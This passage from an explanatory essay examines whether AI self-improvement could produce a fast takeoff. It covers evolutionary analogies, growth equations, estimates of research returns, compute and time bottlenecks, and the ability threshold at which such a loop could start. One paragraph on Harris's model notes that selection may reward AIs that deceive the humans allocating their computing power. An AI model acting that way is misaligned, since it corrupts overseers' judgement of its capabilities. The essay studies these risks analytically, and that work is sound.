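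Christiano objected that the analogy leaves out the work he cares about, such as AI helping engineers design better robots long before it is itself the best robot. Evolution has no parallel to this, he argued, because early humans could not help it improve cheetahs. He expects AI that is only mediocre at research to be extremely valuable, and to attract huge investment, years before AI could take over the world.

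The November discussion included a small test of the two views. EfficientZero, a program that had learned Atari games from only 100,000 frames of play, at first made Yudkowsky think the idea of steady progress might be refuted. An outside estimate then put the gain over the previous method at about fourfold. Christiano guessed that the two preceding years had brought gains of about fourfold and twofold. Yudkowsky agreed that a fourfold gain did not challenge Christiano's view and later conceded that he had lost the point.

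Programming provides a larger test. When OpenAI's first coding model, Codex, was new, Christiano predicted that coding assistants would start out poor, improve gradually, and speed up programming a great deal before any drastic transformation of the world. By 2026, AI wrote most of the code at the leading AI companies. Yudkowsky had said he would not be very surprised if the technology stagnated for five years, or if programmers everywhere adopted it within two. The outcome is therefore compatible with Yudkowsky's view, but Christiano deserves more credit because his prediction was more definite.

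But Christiano underestimated the pace. He guessed that Codex might earn less than $10 million a year at first, then double annually, which would give at most $320 million after five years. Anthropic reported that its coding tool had reached an annual revenue rate of $1 billion by late 2025.

### The loss of learning at death

Another explanation, which Pope set out in April 2023, is based on the fact that brains learn much faster than genes change. On this account, the animals of each generation perform billions of steps of learning and then die, and nearly everything they learned is lost. Only a slight change in the balance of genes remains. Humans found a way to pass on some of what they had learned, so learning could build on its earlier results for the first time.

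Pope supports this with a rough calculation. If a brain makes two updates a second, it makes about 1.2 billion in a generation of 20 years, while evolution makes one. Even if only one ten-thousandth of what people learn enters the culture permanently, culture would still advance about 100,000 times as fast as genetic evolution. The calculation treats an update in one brain as equal in value to a generation of selection, and Pope offers no measurement of the share that enters the culture, so the result shows only how large the effect could be.

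On this account, AI development has no similar reserve of wasted learning. Developers put much of their computing power into a single large training run, rather than training billions of systems for a lifetime each, making one small change to the design and deleting them all. They usually train a new model from scratch, but Pope points out that each leading model uses far more computation than the one before. If each used ten times as much, all the earlier models together would have used only 11 per cent as much computation as the newest, so even perfect reuse of their learning would not cause a jump like the human one.

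Young animals of many species learn by watching their parents, and beavers inherit dams that earlier generations built. If any transfer of learning were enough, many species should have built civilisations. A better version of the argument is that knowledge keeps growing only when each generation can pass on more than it received. A lioness may teach her cubs to hunt as well as she does, and they may teach their own cubs no more than that. Each generation then has the same fixed advantage over animals that learn nothing from their parents.

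That version still does not explain what allowed the amount to grow. The cause may have been greater capacity to learn from others, larger groups, or a particular invention such as symbolic language. If a single invention made the difference, the human lead would look less like the result of a bottleneck peculiar to evolution and more like the result of a discovery that AI researchers might also make. The long wait for farming suggests that at least one more change was needed after humans had language and culture.

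*Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* explains that Pope wants to remove the human example from the debate rather than use it as evidence for his own side. He does not conclude that takeoff must be slow, and he names two ways a fast one could still happen. AI could contribute to AI research, with progress speeding up sharply around the time it contributed more than people did, or it could seek out new training data that gave it useful abilities. He expects either to produce a smaller relative jump than culture did, because neither would suddenly make use of as much previously wasted learning.

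### Whether AI can keep learning by itself

Steven Byrnes doubted that evolution was a good model for AI development, but he thought Pope had overlooked autonomous learning. Mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper, he suggested, would come out knowing more mathematics without having received any new data. The game program AlphaZero could also keep improving by playing against itself. Language models in 2023 could not keep improving their weights without limit in a comparable way. If somebody made this kind of learning work in a general system, Byrnes argued, the result could be a fast takeoff, just as AlphaZero had gone from nothing to superhuman play within days.

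Byrnes returned to the idea in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* (2025). Humans went from making stone tools to making nuclear weapons in 100,000 years with basically the same brains. Byrnes therefore treats autonomous learning as a source of progress separate from larger training runs and from AI that does AI research. He also changes the evolutionary analogy to allow for Pope's criticism. As *A Lens on the Sharp Left Turn* describes it, he replaces evolution with an intelligent designer called "Ev", who sets up the first humans and then goes away for 100,000 years. The analogy then requires only a learner that continues for a long time without close supervision, rather than billions of discarded lifetimes.

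Another participant in the 2023 discussion doubted that autonomous learning was so special, because a language model could already improve at formal mathematics by setting itself theorems and trying to prove them. The participant argued that developers had not put much work into such methods because training on human text was cheaper. As text became scarcer, developers would turn to them, and the methods would probably improve gradually, like everything else. An abrupt takeoff would require one very large improvement in method, and the participant saw no reason why autonomous learning would make one especially likely.

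Later systems support part of this reply. DeepSeek's R1-Zero, described in January 2025, learned to reason at length by trial and error on problems with checkable answers, without worked examples from people. During training, its score on an American mathematics contest rose from 15.6 to 71 per cent. In Absolute Zero, a method from May 2025, the model also invents its own programming tasks, and a program checks the solutions. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof can keep adjusting its weights while it works on a hard problem, by practising on variations of that problem. By late 2026, AI had proved theorems that mathematicians had been trying to prove for decades, so such systems can do more than repeat what people have already worked out.

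These successes are mostly in fields where a program can check the answer. In most other fields, people still select the data, decide what to reward and judge whether the model has improved. A released model also usually keeps the same weights until its developer trains another version. It can save notes and read them later, but that differs from the lasting skill a person gains from a month of practice. Byrnes's objection therefore still applies to open-ended learning across many fields, although it no longer applies to mathematics in the form he gave it in 2023.

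So far, this ability has spread from one type of task to another, as the reply to Byrnes predicted, rather than arriving everywhere at once. Commenters on Byrnes's review disagreed about how well this pattern predicts future progress. One expected progress to stay fairly smooth because it had been so far, except under recursive self-improvement, especially without a human in the loop. A reply in the same thread, which its writer admitted was uncharitable, compared this to predicting that a jump will never come because none has come yet. A closed loop falls under the first commenter's exception, where past smoothness is the least useful guide.

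### What each account predicts for AI

The explanations are partly compatible. For example, selection may have done little to improve cultural skills for a long time, and culture may then have grown quickly once people could pass on more than they had inherited. But the explanations give different reasons to expect, or not to expect, a jump in AI.

| Explanation of the human lead | Expectation for AI | Evidence in favour | Evidence against |
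|---|---|---|---|
| A threshold in the brain (Yudkowsky) | A small change in design may greatly widen what AI can do | Chimpanzees cannot absorb human knowledge even when they grow up with people | Humans had modern brains for hundreds of thousands of years before farming |
| Accumulated culture (Henrich, Vinding) | AI gets much of the human advantage from human writing, and then adds to a shared stock | Language models gained broad abilities by training on text | Learning from culture itself requires an unusual brain |
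| A change in what selection rewarded (Christiano) | Usefulness rises step by step, and AI assists research before it can do all of it | Coding assistants were valuable long before AI could replace whole research teams | Researchers can overlook important methods for years, as they did with neural networks |
| Learning no longer lost at death (Pope) | No sudden release of wasted learning, so a fast takeoff would need a new feedback loop | AI developers concentrate computation in large training runs | Other animals pass on learning too, and released AI models still keep little of their experience |

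Christiano's account has the most direct support from AI, because he applied it to coding assistants while they still performed poorly. The success of language models supports the cultural account more strongly than the idea of a threshold in the brain. If human power had depended mainly on one special feature of the brain, training a very different kind of system on human writing should not have produced so much of the same ability. However, the AI proofs of 2026 go beyond learning from human writing, because nobody had written those proofs down.

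All three alternatives weaken premise (3). If culture produced much of the human lead, the difference between a chimpanzee and a modern engineer overstates how much six million years of selection improved the brain, so it is weaker evidence that large gains in intelligence were still easy to find near the human level. The same reasoning makes it somewhat more plausible that a loop could start early, because a group of individually limited minds can achieve a lot if each starts from what the others have found.

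## What changes when the product improves the process

Producing a better animal did not make natural selection any better at finding the next one. Premise (4) is that an AI loop would differ, because a more able AI can do better research on its successor. How much this matters depends on how quickly improvements get harder to find, and on what research needs besides intelligence.

### Why evolution was mostly an open loop

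In *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion* (Read the Sequences), Yudkowsky calls what a search produces the object level and how the search works the meta level. Before humans, the object level of life on Earth included cats, butterflies and dinosaurs. The meta level was mutation, recombination and selection, which together are far simpler than a cat. Natural selection kept building on its earlier products, but those products rarely changed how it worked.

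Evolution's products have rarely changed how evolution works. Sexual reproduction is the main exception, and Yudkowsky also counts the cell and DNA, which stores information separately from the molecules that do the cell's work. Genes that affect how accurately cells copy their DNA are a smaller exception, because they change the supply of mutations. Biologists divide the history of life by the few large changes of this kind, yet Yudkowsky thinks any good programmer would think of such ideas in ten minutes. If so, even simple improvements to a search can be very valuable, and evolution made very few of them.

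Human progress, too, has mostly left the process that produces it unchanged, because someone who discovers a better way to reason cannot rebuild their own brain to use it. Yudkowsky expects a break with all earlier history if an AI can redesign the system that does the redesigning. He adds that such analogies support qualitative predictions at best.

### Three ways to feed gains back

Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report on how AI might go from human level to superintelligence, compare recursive improvement with three processes that made humans more capable:

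- Genetic improvement changes the design itself. For an AI, this means its code, its training method and the chips it runs on.
- Cultural improvement works through anything a system produces that saves effort later, such as a tool, a proof or a page of notes. Successors can use these products or train on them. AlphaZero's self-play was improvement of this kind, since its design stayed fixed.
- Cooperative improvement comes from division of labour. Specialists waste less, and the group can spend what they save on more members and further specialisation. Einstein could not have worked out general relativity if he had also had to grow his own food, even with every textbook to hand.

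Recent human progress has come mostly from culture and cooperation. An AI could use both, and could also revise its own design in far less time than a human generation. Genewein and colleagues are less sure about cooperation. Groups of AI agents today gain mostly from working in parallel, and their specialisation is often superficial, since they may all be copies of one model with different instructions.

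This narrows the contrast in premise (4). An AI loop is new in all three respects compared with natural selection, but human civilisation already feeds knowledge and specialisation back into further discoveries, so the main addition there is control over the design of the mind. A loop could therefore begin in its cultural form, with an AI that writes useful tools and training material but cannot yet redesign itself.

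### The growth equations

Suppose that *I*, the ability of whatever the search has produced so far, grows at the rate *P* × *g*(*I*). *P* is the power of the search, or the work it does per unit of time. *g*(*I*) is the gain from each unit of work at the current level of ability, and it falls if improvements get harder to find.

*P* is constant in an open loop but grows with ability, *I*, in a closed one. The simplest assumption is that *P* equals *I*. If *g* is constant, *I* then grows exponentially, because its growth rate is proportional to its current value. In an open loop with the same *g*, *I* would grow by only a fixed amount per unit of time.

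Suppose instead that improvements get easier, with *g* = *I*ᵃ and *a* above zero. In the closed loop, *I* then grows at the rate *I*¹⁺ᵃ. Starting from *I* = 1, it reaches infinity at time 1/*a*, or two units of time when *a* = 0.5. No real process can do this, but the result means growth keeps speeding up until something outside the equation stops it.

If improvements get harder, with *g* = *I*⁻ᵇ, ability in the closed loop grows at the rate *I*¹⁻ᵇ. Growth still accelerates if *b* is below 1. At *b* = 1, the search's increasing power exactly offsets the increasing difficulty, so ability grows at a constant rate. If *b* is above 1, growth slows down. The table gives the time each kind of loop needs to increase ability a hundredfold, starting from *I* = 1.

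| Returns on improvement effort | Open loop (*P* = 1) | Closed loop (*P* = *I*) |
|---|---|---|
| Rising, *g* = √*I* | 18 | 1.8 |
| Constant, *g* = 1 | 99 | 4.6 |
| Falling, *g* = 1/√*I* | 666 | 18 |
| Falling faster, *g* = 1/*I* | 5,000 | 99 |
| Falling steeply, *g* = 1/*I*² | 333,000 | 5,000 |

Closing the loop helps in every row, by as much as raising the returns by one power of *I*. But it does not guarantee an explosion. With steeply falling returns, the closed loop is 67 times faster than the open one and still takes 5,000 units of time.

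The word "accelerate" is confusing here. With *b* = 0.5, ability goes from 1 to 4, 9 and 16 at equal intervals, so it rises by 3, then 5, then 7, but each doubling takes longer than the one before. Many people who write about AI takeoff use exponential growth as the dividing line, so they would say this loop is fizzling out.

Ability also has no natural unit, so the exponents depend on how one measures it. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, notes that there is no agreed conception of intelligence to put into such equations. Economists often measure how efficiently AI uses computers instead, where doubling efficiency means running twice as many copies on the same hardware. Ord calls the result a labour explosion rather than an intelligence explosion. He regards it as something of a lower bound, because AI could also work on becoming more intelligent.

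The same equation can be applied to Yudkowsky's reading of human evolution. If selection on brains stayed equally strong while brains improved steadily, *g* did not fall much, and a closed loop with the same *g* would grow at least roughly exponentially. But if selection grew stronger, as he thinks likely, steady progress would mean that *g* fell. Some of that increase may have come from feedback, since cleverer rivals make intelligence more important. In that case, evolution's loop was not completely open in the human line.

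### The prediction of a stall or a breakthrough

Another way to describe feedback is to count the further gains, *k*, that each gain leads to. One initial improvement leads to *k* more, those lead to *k*² more, and so on. If *k* is below 1, the total number of gains, including the first, is 1/(1 − *k*), which is 2 when *k* = 0.5 and 10 when *k* = 0.9. If *k* is 1 or more, the total grows without limit.

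The total is very sensitive to *k* near the threshold. Raising *k* from 0.5 to 0.6 increases the total from 2 to 2.5, while raising *k* from 0.9 to 0.99 increases it from 10 to 100. A developer who saw modest benefits from feedback could therefore be much closer to a runaway process than those benefits suggest.

In *Hard Takeoff*, Yudkowsky predicted that a self-improving mind would either level off or shoot upwards. He thought it would improve at a pace people could follow only under exactly the right law of diminishing returns. *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion* similarly argues that a weak AI would achieve nothing, like a chimpanzee told to rewrite its own brain, while an AI that can improve its own ability to make improvements would depart from the historical pattern.

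In his 2013 report, Yudkowsky describes three cases:

- With *k* well below 1, there is an "intelligence fizzle". Suppose that an AI's gain is only the logarithm of the work it puts in. A thousand units of work then bring a gain of 3 (using logarithms to base ten), and reinvesting that gain raises it only to about 3.001.
- With *k* slightly above 1, there is "intelligence combustion", in which AI gradually speeds up the growth of the whole economy.
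- With *k* well above 1 and little delay between rounds, there is an "intelligence explosion".

The combustion case shows that Yudkowsky did not think a middle course between stalling and exploding was logically impossible. The growth equations allow it under a wider range of conditions than his prediction suggests. Exponential growth requires *b* to be exactly 0, but any value between 0 and 1 gives growth that neither stops nor explodes. Whether such a loop looks like a stall depends on the unit of time. The loop in the third row of the table needs 18 units, which would be startlingly fast if a unit were a month and hardly noticeable if it were a century.

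Delay matters as much as *k* does. In Fermi's reactor, *k* was 1.0006 and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes, so his team had plenty of time to react. They shut it down after 28 minutes. The reaction was slow because it depended on the 0.6 per cent of neutrons that emerge late, from the decay of fission products. If the immediate neutrons alone had produced the same *k*, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second. In an AI loop, waiting for a new chip factory would take a long time, but a software change can take effect almost at once.

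### How much of each gain survives

In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, Burtsev (2026) breaks the chain-reaction number into three parts that researchers could in principle measure. Recursive gain is how much a small increase in an AI's research ability would raise the productivity of later research if nothing got in the way. Closure is the share of this gain that survives testing, review, training and deployment. Hardening is how much harder progress becomes because the easier discoveries are gone. The loop amplifies its own improvements if gain times closure, divided by hardening, is above 1.

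Suppose a somewhat better AI could raise research productivity by 10 per cent, but half of this gain is lost along the way, and the same improvement makes further progress 4 per cent harder. The ratio of the remaining gain to the added difficulty is 5/4, or 1.25, so the improvement leads to a larger one. If only 30 per cent of the gain survived, the ratio would be 3/4 and the effect would die away.

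The AI is equally able in both cases, so in this model the threshold does not depend on a particular level of ability. A loop could cross it with an AI below human level if the AI's contributions reached the next system efficiently and many easy discoveries remained. People can also remain part of a loop with high closure, as long as they do not delay too much of the work. Rapid progress does not prove that a loop is self-amplifying, because buying more computers or hiring more researchers can speed up progress without changing the ratio.

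Burtsev also ran scenarios on an ability scale from 0, the present, to 1, the limit of the current research approach. He placed human-level AI at 0.5 and superintelligence at 0.8. Without feedback, AI reaches human level after 24 years and superintelligence after 96. With weak feedback, the ratio never gets above about 0.18, but superintelligence arrives 22 years earlier than it does without feedback. When the ratio peaks just above 1 and falls back before AI reaches human level, superintelligence arrives after about 25 years. With the strongest feedback, AI reaches human level after 4.5 years and superintelligence less than six months later.

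Burtsev took the 24 years from expert surveys but chose the strength of feedback and how quickly progress gets harder to illustrate different outcomes, so the scenarios are not forecasts. They still give reason to doubt a sharp division between stalling and breaking through, since a loop that never sustains itself can bring progress forward by decades. A breakthrough can also be temporary. In the model, progress gets harder as AI nears the limit of the current approach, which always ends the self-amplifying period, though a major discovery could move the limit and start another.

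### Hanson's objection

Robin Hanson argued against Yudkowsky that progress comes mostly from many small innovations spread across an economy. If so, a single AI or company cannot accelerate much by improving itself, because it depends on what everyone else discovers. Suppose a company makes 1 per cent of the discoveries it relies on. If an AI doubles the company's research output, the company has only 1 per cent more discoveries to use.

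Yudkowsky's combustion case is his attempt to state Hanson's view, though he notes that Hanson had not confirmed it. The world economy has grown roughly exponentially for decades, as if its *k* were just above 1. In this case, AI does a small part of the world's intellectual work at first and then gradually more. Growth could still become extremely fast, and Hanson has predicted that the world economy might double in between a month and a year, but the acceleration would be shared rather than confined to one system.

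Burtsev's model includes a version of this idea. Suppose there are two laboratories, and each improvement leads to 0.7 further improvements at the same laboratory and 0.4 at the other. Neither could sustain growth alone, since 0.7 is below 1, but together they produce 1.1 improvements from each one. In one of his scenarios, three developers that share a lot get from human level to superintelligence in 2.8 years, while three secretive ones take 6.1 years, even though Burtsev assumes they put in more effort. So even if Hanson is right about where innovation comes from, the loop could still run away across the whole research community.

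The objection is weaker if one company can run enough AI researchers to make the many small discoveries itself. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) calculate in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that OpenAI's computers can produce about 10¹³ tokens (short pieces of text) a day. In one test of AI research tasks, models used about 500,000 tokens on work lasting up to eight hours. They estimate that OpenAI could therefore run about 20 million AI researchers, with a plausible range from 2 million to 200 million. Leading AI companies employ thousands of human researchers.

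The estimate assumes that AI has matched expert researchers and costs no more to run than it does now. It also counts workers rather than different ideas. Twenty million copies of one model may duplicate much of each other's work, whereas the innovators in Hanson's economy have different knowledge and face different problems. A company could probably replace much of the outside research community with AI, but it would need to make the copies pursue different lines of work.

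### Estimates of the returns to software research

In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a report for the research organisation Forethought, Eth and Davidson (2025) tried to use data to estimate the returns. They assume that AI can do all the work of AI research and that the stock of computers stays fixed, so progress has to come from software alone.

They explain the idea with an imaginary AI that writes one research paper a month. After two papers, the AI runs twice as efficiently, so the same computers can run two AIs. If the next doubling requires six papers and the one after that 18, the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing. If each doubling instead requires only 50 per cent more papers than the last, the second takes 1.5 months and each later one takes 75 per cent as long as the one before, so in theory efficiency becomes infinite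 after eight months. Each doubling requires more papers in both cases, but progress speeds up if the number of papers needed grows more slowly than the number of AIs writing them.

Eth and Davidson summarise this as *r*, the number of times software doubles when total research to date doubles. If *r* is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last. In the growth equations, *b* is 1/*r* − 1, so a loop with *r* between 0.5 and 1 still adds more ability each year than the year before, even though its doublings get longer. The table gives the central estimates of *r* that Eth and Davidson cite from the research group Epoch AI, and how each would affect the length of successive doublings.

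| Area of research | Estimate of *r* | Length of each doubling compared with the last |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 | 119% |
| Linear programming (a type of optimisation) | 1.1 | 94% |
| Image recognition | 1.4 | 82% |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 1.6 | 77% |
| Solving logical satisfiability problems | 3.5 | 61% |

Eth and Davidson consider image recognition the most relevant of these to leading AI systems. Its estimate ranges from 0.8 to 2.4, so the data do not rule out a fizzle. A fizzle could also be fast at first. If the first doubling took a month and *r* was 0.7, software would become about 30 times better in just under a year.

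In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) estimated *r* for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Chan and colleagues report that Ho and Whitfill's central estimates fall between 1.2 and 1.9. Two of the three ranges extend below 1, and the widest runs from about 0.4 to 2.7. Ho and Whitfill find an explosion plausible but consider the available measures of research effort and results very poor. For instance, they estimated the number of researchers in a field by counting the people who had published papers in it.

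Chan and colleagues used the averages to estimate how quickly progress might accelerate. They started with software efficiency doubling in 4.5 months. If each later doubling takes 76 per cent as long as the last, progress becomes ten times faster after about 17 months. However, the averages imply that doubling the number of researchers multiplies the rate of progress by about 2.6. The usual assumption in growth models is that the rate less than doubles, because researchers duplicate one another's work. If the rate exactly doubled and *r* stayed the same, the tenfold speed-up would take about 23 months.

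The estimates may be too high or too low. Computing power grew quickly during the years the data cover, and some software improvements work well only on a large scale, so researchers may have credited software with gains that depended on more computers. But most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's main training, such as better use of tools. They also measure the computing power needed to train an AI rather than to run it, and the power needed to run it determines how many AI researchers fit on a given set of computers.

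Returns have fallen in many other fields. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that keeping up the historical rate of improvement in computer chips now takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s. But they argue that it is much easier to add AI researchers than human ones. If the combined effect of better chips, more spending and better software continues to grow about tenfold a year, a developer could run 18 times as many AI researchers after little more than a year.

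METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, summarises a study its researchers wrote with seven other economists. They found that the effect of AI ability on the rate of algorithmic progress, which premise (4) depends on, is the most uncertain part of the loop. METR lists several ways an acceleration could fade but does not find the evidence for any of them overwhelming, and says it cannot rule out a long, rapid acceleration.

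All of Eth and Davidson's calculations begin once AI can replace human researchers completely. They are evidence about what a closed loop would do after that point, but they give little support to the claim that the loop can start with a weaker AI.

### Experiments need computers and time

Researchers test most new ideas for AI by training models, which takes computing power. If AI supplies a hundred times as many ideas but the number of computers stays the same, most may have to wait. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used data on four leading AI companies from 2014 to 2024 to study how easily thinking can substitute for computing in AI research.

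Their main model suggests that thinking and computing power are strong substitutes, so better thinking could make up for scarce computers. In an alternative model, experiments have to grow along with the largest AI systems, and more thinking or more computing power is of almost no use without more of the other. The same data therefore support opposite conclusions, depending on whether useful experiments must be nearly as large as the latest systems.

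In the pessimistic case, *P* in the growth equations stops rising with *I* once computers become the limit. The loop is then open again, even though AI does all the thinking. If computers were the limit from the start, a hundredfold improvement with *g* = 1/√*I* would take 666 units of time instead of 18.

Eth and Davidson expect better algorithms to reduce the computing power each experiment needs, so that researchers can run more experiments on the same computers. This helps less if the relevant experiments keep getting larger. Researchers can already predict some, but not all, large-scale results from very small trials. The transformer, the network design behind modern language models, improves results much more in large training runs than in small ones, so small experiments would have understated its value. Chan and colleagues consider the evidence mixed and want companies to release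 more data.

Time is a separate limit. The largest training runs can take three months or more, and a developer with unlimited ideas would still have to wait for them. Ord shows why this delay rules out infinite growth. Suppose each new system's ability equals its predecessor's ability plus the square of that ability. If ability grew continuously at this rate, starting from 1, it would reach infinity after one unit of time. If each round takes a full unit instead, ability goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then about 3.3 million. That is still far faster than exponential growth, but ability stays finite after any number of rounds.

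Ord proves that ability can reach infinity in finite time only if the rounds get shorter so quickly that infinitely many of them fit into that time. In an example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, AI takes over making computers faster. The first doubling of speed takes two years. The AI then thinks twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the next six months, and so on, and infinitely many doublings fit into four years. In practice, some part of each round will have a minimum length. Ord concludes that we should by default expect an explosive loop to grow faster than exponentially but not reach infinity in finite time.

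Delay also limits how quickly a loop can take off in Burtsev's model. With a ratio of 1.25 and half a year between an improvement and its effect on later research, the benefit of a small extra improvement takes at least about 19 months to double, however much research the developer pays for. Developers can avoid some of the delay by improving an existing model instead of training a new one each time, although nobody knows how far this can go.

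### When feedback makes the process worse

An AI that redesigns the improvement process can introduce mistakes that make later rounds worse. The growth equations leave out this risk because they assume that a better AI always improves the next round. Evolution didn't face it, since no animal, however badly designed, could damage natural selection.

*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) models programs that design their own successors. In biology, mutations are mostly small and random, and a later mutation can reverse an earlier one. The programs in Harris's model instead form a branching tree, and no lineage returns to an earlier design. People decide how much computing power to give each program's descendants, and this amount is the program's fitness.

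Fitness can fall to zero in this model. In the simplest case, each program designs exactly one successor, every successor is worse than its parent, and there is no other lineage to select. With several lineages, a program's long-term success depends on how well its descendants do over many generations, as well as on its own fitness. For example, a lineage that multiplies by 4 and by 1 in alternate generations grows about a thousandfold in ten generations. One that multiplies by 2.2 every generation grows more than 2,600-fold, although its average multiplier is lower.

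Harris proves that, under two assumptions, the population ends up with the highest fitness it can reach. Fitness must have an upper limit, and every program must have at least some minimum chance of starting a line of descendants just like itself. The second assumption means a good design can survive even if most attempts to improve it fail. A developer can get a similar effect by keeping old versions and going back to them when a new one performs poorly. The highest fitness a population can reach may still be far below that of the best possible design, because it depends on which designs the starting program and its descendants can produce.

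An AI can also have high fitness without being useful to people. If AIs can gain computing power by being capable or by deceiving the people who judge them, selection favours both capability and deception. Harris suggests allocating computing power based on objective tasks rather than human judgement. Genewein and colleagues consider the lack of a suitable test for general intelligence, especially above human level, an unsolved problem that could cause a self-improvement loop to stall or degenerate.

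## How able an AI must be for its own improvement loop to start

The growth equations assume that the loop is already running and that the AI can improve its successor at least a little. They don't specify how able the AI must be to do that. Good started with a machine better than every human at every intellectual task, and later writers have put the minimum anywhere from an infant's ability to that of a community of research scientists.

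### Yudkowsky's range

Yudkowsky describes the range of possibilities by its two extremes. At the lower extreme are programs that already existed in 2013 and had not started an intelligence explosion. An optimising compiler, for example, rewrites programs so that they run faster. It can do this to its own code, but doing so repeatedly does not lead to an intelligence explosion. Genetic algorithms, which mutate and recombine candidate designs, had produced good radio antennas but nothing close to a spider's brain.

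The upper extreme is what Yudkowsky calls a "fast parallel von Neumann", an AI as good at computer science as John von Neumann would have been, but faster and able to explore many ideas at once. If even this AI could not build something better than itself, he reasons, people could not do so either. His median guess for the starting point is somewhere in the middle of the range, and he says he bases it mostly on ignorance. The middle could still be at or above human level, because a fast parallel von Neumann would be far more productive than any human research team, and an AI could fall well short of it and still equal a good human scientist.

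The argument for a lower threshold is that search can make up for a lack of intelligence. Natural selection had no intelligence, and by one estimate that Yudkowsky cites, it went through 10³⁰ to 10⁴⁰ organisms before it produced humans. Human engineers are intelligent but have tried far fewer designs. Yudkowsky pictures a frontier around all the combinations of intelligence and search tried so far. A project might start an intelligence explosion by crossing that frontier at any point, either by searching more designs than anything equally intelligent has or by being more intelligent than anything that has searched as many.

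Projects had crossed this frontier many times by 2013 without starting a self-improvement loop. Yudkowsky therefore thought the next crossing had much less than a 50 per cent chance of starting one, but that some crossing in the coming decades was much more likely to. He supports this with Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates the chance of a first success after *n* failures as 1/(*n* + 2). After eight failures, the next attempt has a 10 per cent chance of success, and the next nine have a 50 per cent chance of including at least one success. The rule is weak support here because it assumes that success is possible. After 98 failed perpetual motion machines, it would give a 50 per cent chance that at least one of the next 99 will work.

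Yudkowsky also describes how he could be wrong. He writes that mice would have a hard time doing better than chance at modifying mice. If every AI less able than a computer scientist has the same trouble improving AIs, people will have to make the improvements until an AI can do competent computer science. He adds in a footnote that a cautious developer might impose this threshold deliberately by requiring an AI to prove that a change to itself is safe before making it.

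### Children as an example of self-improvement

Every human adult was once an infant who could not speak or count. *AI self-improvement is possible*, a 2023 essay by the blogger bhauth, treats this as evidence that self-improvement can start from subhuman ability.

According to bhauth, humans take unusually long to grow up because simpler systems in a child's brain build and train more capable ones. A long childhood is a serious disadvantage for an animal, and body size does not explain it, since horses are larger and reach full size sooner. From this, bhauth infers that the brain needs the time, and then rules out two other reasons why it might. Passing signals through many more layers would slow people's reactions, but they react about as quickly as other animals of their size. Nor does it seem that humans just have a better network that learns in the ordinary way but more slowly, because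 the cleverest adults were usually ahead as children too, and artificial networks that end up performing better also tend to do better early in training.

A second argument concerns self-control. A person on a diet may eat the cakes in front of them despite having decided not to. bhauth concludes that a simpler system, which deals with hunger, can inspect the conscious mind and overrule it. Such systems adapt too much to be fixed by the genes, so bhauth takes them for earlier links in a chain in which each system produced a more capable one. If so, the chain began below human ability. Signals in wires travel about a million times as fast as those in nerves, and the essay estimates that an AI could go through the same development in between five minutes and a day, if all of it could run in parallel. (Twenty years divided by a million is about ten minutes.)

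An argument by elimination can fail if it leaves out an alternative, and a commenter suggested one. A larger head would make birth dangerous, so babies are born with small brains, and much of the brain's growth has to happen afterwards. Children also spend those years learning from adults, who already have the abilities in question.

But even if bhauth is right about childhood, natural selection had already shaped the infant's brain to develop into an adult's, and the child's genes don't change along the way. Childhood shows that a weak mind can develop into a strong one when its design already exists, whereas an AI loop has to find better designs. It is therefore better evidence for the autonomous learning that Byrnes described than for a closed loop.

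Children level off when they become adults, and neither people nor their institutions become superintelligent by improving themselves. bhauth credits this objection to Robin Hanson and suggests that harmful mutations may hold people back, or that further self-improvement would change their goals too much to be worth it. Either would explain the plateau without steeply diminishing returns, but bhauth gives no direct evidence for them.

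### Programs that ran out of steam

For half a century, AI researchers tried to write programs that would keep learning, but the programs kept stalling at a low level. Some concluded that a machine that improves itself without limit is impossible and called the idea the "bootstrap fallacy". Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, weighs the arguments on both sides. AM and Eurisko, which Douglas Lenat wrote to discover new concepts, came closest. Both worked well at first but then stalled, because each discovery gave them more material to combine and the possibilities multiplied faster than the programs could search them.

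Animals seem to have similar ceilings. Chimpanzees learn a good deal, but Hall points out that they will never create even a chimpanzee-level AI, however long they work on it. He also distinguishes the ability to build an equal from the ability to keep improving indefinitely. People might one day build an AI equal to themselves, and that AI might build another equal to itself, without either having the second ability.

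Evolution is a counterexample to the bootstrap fallacy. It faced the same difficulty as AM, since each new structure added to the possible next ones. On that reasoning, it should have stalled at single-celled life. Hall infers that living things have some way of representing designs that keeps the search manageable as the designs grow more complex. He thinks software could probably use it too, but nobody has worked out what it is. A program that only mutates and selects may therefore lack something that natural selection had.

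Hall finds the example of science more convincing. Individual scientists have poor memories, get set in their ways and die, yet he sees no upper limit to what the scientific community can learn. He suggests that the average person may fall just short of the ability needed for unlimited improvement, but that an IQ of about 140, which he associates with research scientists, may be enough. He concludes that a takeoff would require a community of AIs at the level of research scientists and would therefore come later and more slowly than many people expected.

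Science shows that such a community is sufficient, but not that it is necessary. If working together makes up for the limits of individual scientists, it might also do so for somewhat weaker minds. Hall's timetable also relied on his forecast that the first human-level AIs would be "secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers", but programming became one of the first skilled jobs that AI did well.

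### The introspection threshold

In the late 1940s von Neumann noticed that machines usually make things simpler than themselves, while living things have descendants at least as complex as themselves. He suggested that machines below a critical level of complexity can build only simpler machines, but that machines above it can build more complex ones, and the process can become "explosive".

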